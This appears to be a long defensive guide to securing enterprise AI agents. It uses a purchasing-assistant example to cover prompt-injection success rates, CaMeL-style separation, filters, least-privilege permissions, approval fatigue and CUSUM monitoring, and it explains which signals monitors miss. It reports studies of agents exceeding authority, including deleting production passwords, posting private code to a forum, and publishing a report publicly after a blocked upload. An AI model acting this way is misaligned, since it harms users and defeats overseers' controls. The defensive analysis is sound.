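A system with a 1% attack success rate can still be at risk, because an attacker can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%.

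Real attack attempts aren't independent, because they share a target. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was using a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, 24 of them would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The actual rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, evidently because attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and not at all in others.

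Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 5 show the same pattern. The older version of Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. If all 40 scenarios had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each should have produced at least one success in about 18 of them, but Shade succeeded in only seven.

At the extreme, an average of 1% could mean that one company in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. If an attacker sent 100 emails to one of the 99, they would all fail. A company can't tell from a published average which group it belongs to, so it needs to test its own agent repeatedly, with its own tools and instructions.

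An attacker who doesn't care which company pays has an easier job. If the attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 companies and the average success rate is 1%, the result is ten wrong payments on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Each company receives only one suspicious email.

### Which signals appear before the harmful call

The draft register's signal for prompt injection is an instruction in untrusted content. Two other signals are based on what the agent does after reading that content.

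| Signal | When it can fire | Does it catch the Northfield attack? | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text addressed to the agent inside untrusted content | When a tool returns the content, before the model reads it | Yes, unless the email merely states that the account has changed | A supplier asks ordering software to quote a reference number |
| A tool call that nothing in the user's request explains | After the model writes the call, before software carries it out | Probably not, because the employee did ask for a payment | The agent takes a sensible extra step, such as checking a delivery date |
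| A recipient or address that first appeared in untrusted content | After the model writes the call, before software carries it out | Yes | The company pays a genuinely new supplier for the first time |

All of these warning signs can appear before the harm occurs, but only suspicious text gives warning before the model has chosen an action. Checks on tool calls give almost no lead time, so they are useful only if the software holds each call until its check has finished.

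The company should also hold some calls that look harmless. Opening a web address that contains private data can reveal that data to whoever runs the site. A rule that checked payments and emails but allowed every web request would miss such leaks.

Suspicious text is also the easiest signal for an attacker to avoid, since the attacker writes the text. An unexplained call is harder to disguise when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task, such as a copy of the mailbox. But it is a weak signal when the attacker only changes a detail of an action the user requested, as in the payment to Northfield.

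The recipient's origin is the best signal of that attack. Software can search the trajectory for the account number and find where it first appeared, without evaluating anyone's wording. The search has to ignore differences in format, such as spaces between the digits. It also needs records from earlier runs. If the assistant copied the attacker's account number into the supplier database last week, today's trajectory will show only that the number came from a trusted database.

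This signal misses harm done through a recipient the company already trusts. If the email gets the assistant to pay Northfield twice, the check raises no alert because the bank account is genuine. To catch the duplicate, the software would have to compare the payment with the invoices already paid.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Some defences still work when the model fails to notice an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, the system must make it impossible for that content to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so their designs limit what an agent can do.

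CaMeL is the most developed example. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It gives planning and reading to separate models, and ordinary software keeps track of where each value came from. For the Northfield invoice, it could work like this:

1. The *planner*, a model that sees the employee's request but none of the emails, writes a short program. The program finds the March invoice, extracts its number and amount, looks up Northfield's account in the supplier database, and makes the payment.
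2. The *reader*, a model with no tools, extracts the number and amount from the email. The attacker may fool it, but all it can do is fill in the blanks that the planner left.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. If the program calculates a new value from old ones, the new value keeps all their labels.
4. Before the payment goes through, the software compares the labels with a policy that the company has written. The policy might require that every bank account come from the supplier database.

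The planner never sees the attacker's email, so the email can't add a step to the program. That protects the choice of actions, but not the values in them. Suppose the planner had written a program that takes the account number from the latest email. Without the label in step 4, the program would follow the planned steps and still send the money to the attacker. The label would stop the payment because the number came from an email.

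*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up on using the system in companies, compares these labels with ordinary restrictions on what a program may access. If those restrictions allow email, an agent influenced by an attacker can still send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow a message whose contents come from a public price list and block one whose contents come from the payroll.

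### What the guarantee covers and what it costs

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't change the planned actions and that no value reaches a tool in a way the policy forbids, though it doesn't rule out every prompt injection. The guarantee holds however clever the attacker is and however many attempts they make, so the 63% calculation no longer applies to the actions it covers.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The employee's request must be genuine, because pasting an attacker's text into it defeats the separation. The software must label every value correctly. The supplier database must be trustworthy, which it isn't if the agent can add accounts to it from emails. The policy must also cover the harm. If it checks only the account, the attacker's email can still change the amount on the invoice, unless the company also requires the amount to match a purchase order.

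CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and some of Python's flexible features make it hard to check a program before running it. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a follow-up paper, argues that this prevents strong guarantees about where information flows, and points to programming languages that enforce information-flow rules before a program starts.

CaMeL also does not block false information when the agent takes no action on it. If the employee asks for a summary of Northfield's emails, the reader can still repeat the attacker's claim about a new account. The employee may then change the account by hand.

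In the original tests, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The gap could be larger for a company whose work depends more on what the agent reads while working on a task.

The hardest requests are those where the user lets untrusted content determine the actions. An employee might reasonably tell an assistant, "Do what Northfield asks in its last email", but the planner can't write the steps without seeing the email. If the email determines the steps, the protection is lost. To keep it, the employee would have to read the email and make a more specific request.

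Other designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe make different trade-offs:

| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to anything it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted content | The agent can't change its plan, and an attacker may still change the values in a call |
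| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The agent loses detail, and can't easily combine facts across documents |
| Dual model | One model plans with placeholders, and another reads the content that fills them | The planner can't use what the content contains to decide what to do next |

A company can combine these designs. The purchasing assistant could use map-reduce to find which of 200 emails contain invoices, since a malicious email could then affect only its own classification. It could pay the invoices by running a program that tracks labels on the data, as in CaMeL. None of the designs suits a question such as "which of these suppliers seems most reliable?" well, but if answering it can't trigger a payment or an email, the company can let an ordinary model read freely.

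### What training and filters add

The strongest argument for training the model to resist attacks is that many people want a general-purpose agent that they can ask to deal with an inbox without specifying which actions each email may trigger. Training also helps with risks that CaMeL leaves open, such as misleading summaries, and doesn't require anyone to write a policy.

Adversarial training has brought large improvements. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In an internal test, the share of attacks planted in outside content that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

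Filters add another check without changing the model. Anthropic has one that inspects tool results before the model acts on them and another that blocks dangerous tool calls. These correspond roughly to the first two signals in the table above. In an earlier Anthropic test of browser agents, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The original safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

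The September results for browser agents are better still. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with both filters on. Results like these led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers. However, no successful attacks in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios. The attacks were also first developed against an older model, so they weren't adapted to these filters.

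Filters looked weaker against the newer version of Shade. The table shows the coding results with and without the filter on incoming text.

| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
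| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The filter stopped more than three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. It hardly changed the number of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Such a filter is valuable against an attacker who sends a single email, but it mainly delays one who keeps trying. The delay is useful only if the company notices the blocked attempts and responds.

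Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat its two filters independently, since one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each missed 10% of attacks, and the misses were unrelated, the two together would miss 1%. But an attacker can look for text that gets past both, so the real figure could be between 1% and 10%. Measuring the benefit of the second filter therefore requires testing both together.

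A safety filter for one danger can weaken protection against another. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like risky cybersecurity work, a separate filter passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test against the newer Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and all the successful attacks were among those. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic is trying to improve how the filters interact. In the meantime, a company that uses such a service should log which model answered at each step, because an attack may reach a different model from the one the company tested.

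For the purchasing assistant, it makes sense to start with the firm rule on payments, because a wrong payment is expensive and the company can specify exactly where bank account details should come from. Training and filters can then cover reading, summarising and searching, which have no such rule. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved. A company that relies on the model alone to protect its payments therefore depends on attackers giving up before they succeed.

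## Excessive agency: permissions, approvals and user authority

A firm rule on payments limits what the purchasing assistant can do for an attacker who has fooled it. The same approach works for the assistant's other powers, and for mistakes that involve no attacker. OWASP names three causes of excessive agency:

- *Too many functions.* The agent has tools that its job doesn't require, such as a document reader that can also delete files, or a plug-in that developers tried out and forgot to remove.
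- *Too broad permissions.* The job requires the tool, but the tool reaches too far. A tool for reading data may log in to the database with an account that can also change and delete records.
- *Too much autonomy.* The agent carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without asking anyone to confirm them.

### What the agent can do and what the user has authorised

Let *C* be the set of operations that the agent's credentials allow, and *U* the set that the user has authorised for the current task. The agent's excess agency is *C* \ *U*, the operations in *C* that are not in *U*. Each operation includes its details, so paying Northfield $1,200 and paying Northfield $12,000 are different operations, even though the agent uses the same tool for both.

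Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay Northfield's March invoice, which is for $1,200.

| What the credentials allow | What this task needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Read every email in the mailbox | Read Northfield's recent emails | All other emails |
| Send email to anyone | Nothing | All sending |
| Open any web page | Nothing | All browsing |
| Read and edit the supplier database | Read Northfield's record | Other records, and all editing |
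| Pay any amount to any account | Pay $1,200 once to Northfield's recorded account | Every other payment |

This task doesn't require sending email or browsing, and the database and payment permissions are too broad. The table doesn't show excessive autonomy, because that can be a problem even if the agent can make only the one authorised payment, which could still be a mistake. If half the paper never arrived, for example, the company might want someone to confirm the payment first.

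An agent's credentials usually stay the same from day to day, but what the user authorizes it to do changes with every request. Permission to send email, for example, is excessive until an employee asks the agent to email a supplier. If a company permanently grants every permission that any task might need, the agent has far more permissions than it needs for each task.

*U* is also harder to write down than *C*. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what the user's words strictly require, what the user would want, and what the organisation's policy permits. An employee who asks for a payment may not mention the supplier database, but would expect the assistant to look up the account there. Researchers set the boundary of *U* differently, which affects the rates they report.

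### How often agents do more than the user asked

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests in which coding agents received ordinary requests that they could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that held two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

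Qu and colleagues count an action as overeager if the user did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads sensitive data. The share of runs with at least one such action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. The software around the model affected this rate more than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because a human reviewer agreed with only 76% of a sample of the flagged violations.

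In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. They turned these into 286 test tasks that extend beyond coding to areas such as travel, finance and office work. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its settings. The rate was almost the same (19.1%) in runs where the agent completed the task, so completion was no evidence that the agent had stayed within its instructions.

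These tasks recreate situations in which agents have already gone wrong, so the company shouldn't expect its assistant to overstep on one invoice in five. The comparisons between conditions are more useful. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under ordinary pressures, such as a colleague's message or an old note in the agent's memory, and 17.6% of the time under malicious instructions, possibly because developers train models to resist attacks but give less attention to everyday pressures. More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped.

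OverAct uses the strictest definition of authority and counts the tools an agent calls beyond the smallest set that the user's words require. For "check my balance", one call is enough, and looking up the transaction history is excess. All seven models exceeded this limit, by an average of about 0.7 calls per request. They called about 2.7 times as many tools as required when the request was vague, but almost no extra ones when it was precise.

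Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest an explanation based on costs. Suppose an unnecessary call costs *c*⁺ and leaving out a necessary one costs *c*⁻. An agent that wants to keep the expected cost low should call a tool if the probability that the task needs it is above

τ = *c*⁺ ÷ (*c*⁺ + *c*⁻)

If missing a necessary call is four times as harmful as making an unnecessary one, the threshold τ is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The agent should then call any tool with more than a 20% chance of being necessary, and a vague request puts more tools above that threshold. This interpretation would explain the results, but the mechanism is unproven. It also suggests that developers who reward agents only for finishing tasks will encourage extra calls.

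Telling an agent what the user has authorised helps, though perhaps less than early results suggested. Qu and colleagues tested this by removing the paragraph about authorisation from 76 hand-picked tasks, and one model's rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1%. In a larger, more varied set of tasks, the difference for that model was only 2.6 percentage points.

Tests with a persistent user produce much higher rates. In Jia, Tong and colleagues' *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a simulated user spends up to four turns pressing the agent to cut corners, for example by closing a building permit before a fire inspection. The 12 agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs on average. That figure is relevant to a company whose employees might push the assistant to skip a check, but it is weak evidence of how often agents take actions nobody requested.

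### Signals, and what they can mean innocently

Once the agent is running, the company has to look for attempts to exceed the user's authority. Each sign of such an attempt has a harmless explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Signal | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused call | The agent tried something outside its authority | The permission list left out something the task needs |
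| Second route after a refusal | The agent is working around a rule | The agent found a permitted way to do the job |
| Request for wider access | The agent is extending its reach | The task really did grow, and the agent asked, as it should |
| Credentials not issued for the task | The agent found a password and used it | A developer left a shared password in the tool's settings |
| First use of a powerful tool | The agent has moved beyond its usual work | The task is legitimate but rare, such as a year-end refund |

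Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, show how common the innocent explanations can be. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under strict security rules. In 32 of the tasks, the usual solution broke a rule, but another solution followed the rules. An agent that was refused in one of these tasks had to find another solution to succeed.

When an agent's first attempt fails, trying another way is a problem if it leads to the result a rule was meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. If the payment system rejects a payment to an unlisted account and the assistant then tries to add that account to the supplier database, the software should stop the run. A log entry is enough when a website fails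 to load and the assistant looks up a delivery date in an email instead.

The refusal message should state that a rule blocked the call and name someone who can grant an exception. An agent that can't tell a forbidden action from a broken tool has good reason to keep trying. Davidovich and colleagues' agents weren't told about the rules and saw only ordinary errors. They seldom stopped early, and the extra failures were mostly runs that hit the time limit or ended with a wrong solution.

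A refused call does no damage, so refusals usually give some warning before harm occurs. But they only happen if the assistant's permissions are limited. The payment system will never refuse an assistant that is allowed to pay anyone, so a log with no refusals may only mean that the assistant's permissions are too broad.

### Narrowing the gap

The most reliable way to prevent an agent from taking an action is to remove the tool that allows it. OWASP recommends specific tools over open-ended ones, such as a tool that writes a file instead of one that runs any command. The purchasing assistant's payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the supplier, account and amount itself. The model then couldn't enter an attacker's account number.

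The agent also needs its own identity, so that the company can limit its access and tell its actions apart from the employee's. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the security chief of a company that sells data-access controls, argues that an agent shouldn't inherit all of its user's access because it may use that access in ways nobody anticipated. OWASP recommends that the agent act in the context of the specific user. A company can follow both recommendations by letting the agent do only what its own permissions and the user's permissions both allow. The agent then can't show an employee a colleague's salary or read the employee's medical file, even though the employee can open that file.

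Short-lived credentials bring *C* closer to *U* for each task. When the employee approves the March invoice, the software issues a credential that works for that invoice and expires after, say, ten minutes or one payment. An attacker who steals it the next day can't use it. The time limit doesn't protect against a mistake made within those ten minutes, so the credential's permissions must also be narrow.

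Next comes a rule engine, which is ordinary software that checks every tool call against written rules. It should deny by default, so that a call fails unless some rule allows it. For the March invoice, the engine could allow a payment only if:

1. the invoice number is the one the employee approved;
2. the account matches the supplier database, which the assistant can't edit;
3. the amount is $1,200;
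4. nobody has already paid the invoice.

A list of forbidden actions is weaker than denial by default, because its author has to think of every bad action in advance. In guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the cloud company AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call denial by default the most critical pattern for securing agents. They name two rule engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS developed Cedar, so this is partly a vendor's advice, though the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a similar default for unattended runs of Claude Code, which deny any call that needs approval unless a rule or another automatic check allows it.

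Writing a rule in the agent's instructions is no substitute for enforcing it in software. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code. A classifier matched 16.6% of them to a built-in control, but this is an overestimate because only about a third of its matches agreed with human labels. Permission rules can block a command or a file, but they can't easily express "never commit secrets", which depends on what the file contains. Similarly, the payment system can enforce "never pay a disputed invoice" only if somebody records disputes somewhere it can check.

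Some actions should wait for a person's approval even when the agent has permission to take them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists actions involving payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders as needing explicit oversight, though the form varies. A routine $40 payment to a regular supplier might need only a log entry, while a first payment to a new supplier might need a person to confirm it.

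The last measure is a way to undo what the agent has done. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends keeping backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach, since an agent that can delete both the records and their backups could make the loss permanent. The company can also delay the agent's actions so that employees have time to cancel mistakes. For example, the assistant's payments could go into a queue that the bank processes at five o'clock.

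### Passing work to another agent

When an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the second agent should get only the permissions that the first agent has and the smaller task requires. If the purchasing assistant asks a helper to find the invoices among 200 emails, the helper needs to read those emails for a few minutes. It doesn't need to send email or make payments, even though the assistant can do both. Scott gives the same advice and adds that the permissions shouldn't outlast the task.

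The helper can get around its narrow permissions if it can ask a more powerful agent to act for it. Suppose the helper reads a malicious email and reports that Northfield's invoice is urgent and must be paid to a new account. If the assistant treats the report as an instruction, the helper has in effect gained the power to pay. The payment system therefore has to compare each payment with the employee's original request, whichever agent asked for the payment.

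This requires a record that links every call to that request. Scott points out that if a log entry shows only that a service account opened sensitive data, no one can tell from it who authorised the access or why. Users also find these chains of calls hard to follow. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one engineer said it was impossible to see what an agent's helpers were doing or what instructions they had.

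### Whether human approval catches bad actions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that even new users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval.

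A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them. But other evidence suggests *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be worse.

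Researchers can measure how much protection approval provides only if they include requests that a reviewer should reject. Three studies from the second half of 2026 did this.

| Study and method | Requests to reject | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | 6 of 12 | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence shown | 6 of 12 | 24% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
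| Yan, user's own rules | 7 of 18 | 67% of those shown to the user |
| Anthropic, coding session | 1 per session | 86% |

In the largest experiment, Anthropic's research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces the prompts, and testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than engineers working on their own code. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue.

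Harmful requests were much rarer in this experiment than in the other two, which may explain part of the difference. When half the requests are bad, reviewers soon learn to be suspicious. Approvals at a company are more like those in Anthropic's test, with one bad payment among dozens of good ones, so the lower approval rates in the other studies are probably too optimistic.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines a different cause of bad approvals. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A malicious note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer who sees only the last step can't tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

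Each of the 80 reviewers used one of four types of prompt. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact inputs reduced this to 43%, and adding the original instruction and a full log reduced it to 33%. The fourth type presented the same facts but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and reviewers who saw it approved 24%. This last improvement could be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people. However, the median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth type, compared with 16 with the short description, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

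Rules that users write in advance might reduce repeated prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's requests. Some participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

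Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among people who approved every action individually. Part of this gap arises because "never" rules blocked some actions before participants saw them, so those refusals weren't counted. Even counting the blocked actions, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed from the start.

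Approving an agent's overreach can be reasonable. In the individual-approval group, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have thought the call was a good idea. Their approval extended the agent's authority to cover it. The more serious problem is when people approve an action without understanding what they are permitting, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish these approvals from informed ones.

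People seem to judge a whole plan more critically than a single step. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that oversight also includes setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results.

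For the purchasing assistant, the company should require few approvals and make each one informative. An employee would quickly approve a request that reads "Allow payment of $1,200 to Northfield?" The warning "Northfield's account number changed today, and the new number came from an email" gives the employee a reason to stop. The register should count approval as only a partial check, because an employee can approve a payment without examining it.

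Agents can also ask for guidance without being required to. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software and type of task, but agents may simply ask more often in runs where they are already cautious, rather than overstep less because they asked.

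An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did. But it still missed 11% of them, and relying on a model's judgement conflicts with the AWS and SANS guidance that "the model is never the control". As with prompt injection, a company can combine exact rules for payments with a classifier for actions that are too varied for rules. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

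### What the limits cost

Maccherone objected to OWASP's ranking, arguing that an agent needs a good deal of freedom to find and repair faults. There is good evidence that limits make agents less successful and more expensive to run. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the strictest rules restricted internet access, file changes and administrative powers. Under these rules, the agents' success rates fell by 7 to 18 percentage points and their cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Davidovich and colleagues work for Accomplish AI, an agent company, but they have released the software so that others can repeat the tests.

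These figures come from applying one general set of rules to every task rather than fitting permissions to each one. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the rules, which alone could account for a loss of up to 8 points. Limits that match the work can cause much smaller losses. In OverAct, giving agents an exact list of permitted tools greatly reduced unnecessary calls without making them miss more of the necessary ones. OpenHands, which overstepped least in Qu and colleagues' tests, also completed slightly more tasks than the other three products, although its results leave out runs that timed out.

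The exact list in OverAct came from people who already knew the right answer, but a company often doesn't know it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore had the agent justify each planned call by pointing to the user's request, and removed the calls it couldn't justify. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43% without an exact list, but it relies on the agent's judgement, so it gives no guarantee.

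Permissions are hardest to set for repairs because nobody knows in advance what will break. An assistant with permission to edit the supplier database could correct a wrong account number in seconds, or replace a correct one with an attacker's. It can instead investigate with read-only access and propose the correction, and an employee can grant permission for that one change. This makes repairs slower, and for a fault that costs thousands of dollars a minute, the delay might be worse than the risk. A company that faces such faults could let the agent make changes it can automatically reverse, such as restarting a server, and still require approval for changes to bank details.

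## Monitoring trials: how early the signals come and how often they are wrong

Permissions and approvals limit what an agent can do, but they don't show whether a permitted run is going wrong. Monitors are meant to detect this while there is still time to act. LivePlan monitored coding agents using hand-written rules. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and raise an alarm when a run deviates. The study covers 2,823 agent runs, 770 of them with real tools. The agents used three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

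### How small surprises add up to an alarm

After each step, software converts the record into three groups of numbers, which summarise the text, measure how uncertain the model was about its words, and describe the action, including the tool, the time it took and any error. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's numbers, and its prediction error is the "surprise" of that step. It needs no examples of failure, which helps a company that has thousands of healthy runs but only a handful of known bad ones. Processing a step takes less than a thousandth of a second.

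Healthy runs also contain odd steps, so one surprise is weak evidence. The monitor therefore keeps a running total, a method called CUSUM that statisticians have used since the 1950s:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the surprise at step *t*, scaled so that a typical healthy step scores about 0. We subtract the allowance *k* at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The total starts at 0 and can't go below it, so a long quiet stretch can't offset a later failure. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total passes 3.

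| Step | Surprise z | Calculation | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.9 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 3.8 (alarm) |

No single step scores above 1.6, so a rule that waited for one step above 3 would have missed this failure.

Dubey keeps a separate total for each group of numbers and uses the largest, because an average would dilute a change that appears in only one group. He sets the threshold using another set of healthy runs. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, the threshold is the level that only 5% of those runs ever exceed.

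### Which failures the monitor catches

Dubey caused most of the failures deliberately by inserting a fault partway through a run, so the step at which each of these failures began is known. The table shows how detection varied between nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every failure.

| Failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| One tool error leading to others | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of the nine sets |
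| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

The monitors missed almost all slow goal drift. If an agent strays a little at a time, each step looks much like the one before and the surprise stays small. In the example above, a run in which every step scored 0.4 would never raise the total above 0. A smaller *k* would catch such a run, but totals would also build up in healthy runs. The purchasing assistant's forty steps of comparing prices could easily look this smooth, so a statistical monitor can't replace a log of changes to the plan.

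Corrupted content is hard to detect for a different reason. The agent may behave normally while it works with bad data. Dubey added measurements of the tool results, such as whether a result was well formed and related to the query, and detection rose from 28% to 59%. But no measurement of this kind can catch a plausible wrong value. If the supplier database returns $1,240 for a $1,420 invoice, nothing in the run looks strange. Somebody has to compare the amount with an outside reference, such as the purchase order.

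The same division appeared in ATBench, another research group's collection of agent runs. The monitor caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. The monitor is therefore better suited to the register's row on excessive agency than to the row on hallucination.

Failures that arose naturally were harder to detect. Of 30 runs without inserted faults, 11 failed. In seven of these, the agent stopped without giving an answer. The monitors could not detect this, but a five-line check for an empty final step found all seven. The monitors caught one of three fabrications. The sample is small, but it is a reason to treat the rates in the table as optimistic.

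Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge that checks the record for failures. It caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of corrupted-context cases, all of which the statistical monitor caught in the same set of runs. Using both therefore makes more sense than choosing one.

Sending the judge only the steps that the monitor flags as suspicious can save money. In a simulation that assumed the judge caught 90% of failures, this kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have produced. With the judge's measured rates, the figure fell to 43%. A company that plans to rely on a judge should test it on labelled runs first.

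### Why a monitor needs recalibrating

A monitor calibrated on one agent may flag another agent's normal behaviour as failure. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. After recalibration on Llama's healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885, so Llama's failures were not unusually hard to detect.

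A provider can cause the same problem by updating a commercial model. A service that passes some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's cybersecurity filter does, might also cause it. Each threshold, like the ratings for prompt injection, therefore needs retesting when the model, tools or settings change.

Refitting the monitor takes about two seconds, but collecting runs that really are healthy takes longer, because a run can reach the right result in the wrong way. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 265 customer-service runs that a benchmark had marked successful and found that 21 of them broke a rule about using tools. A monitor calibrated on such runs would classify those violations as normal.

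### Checks that recompute the answer

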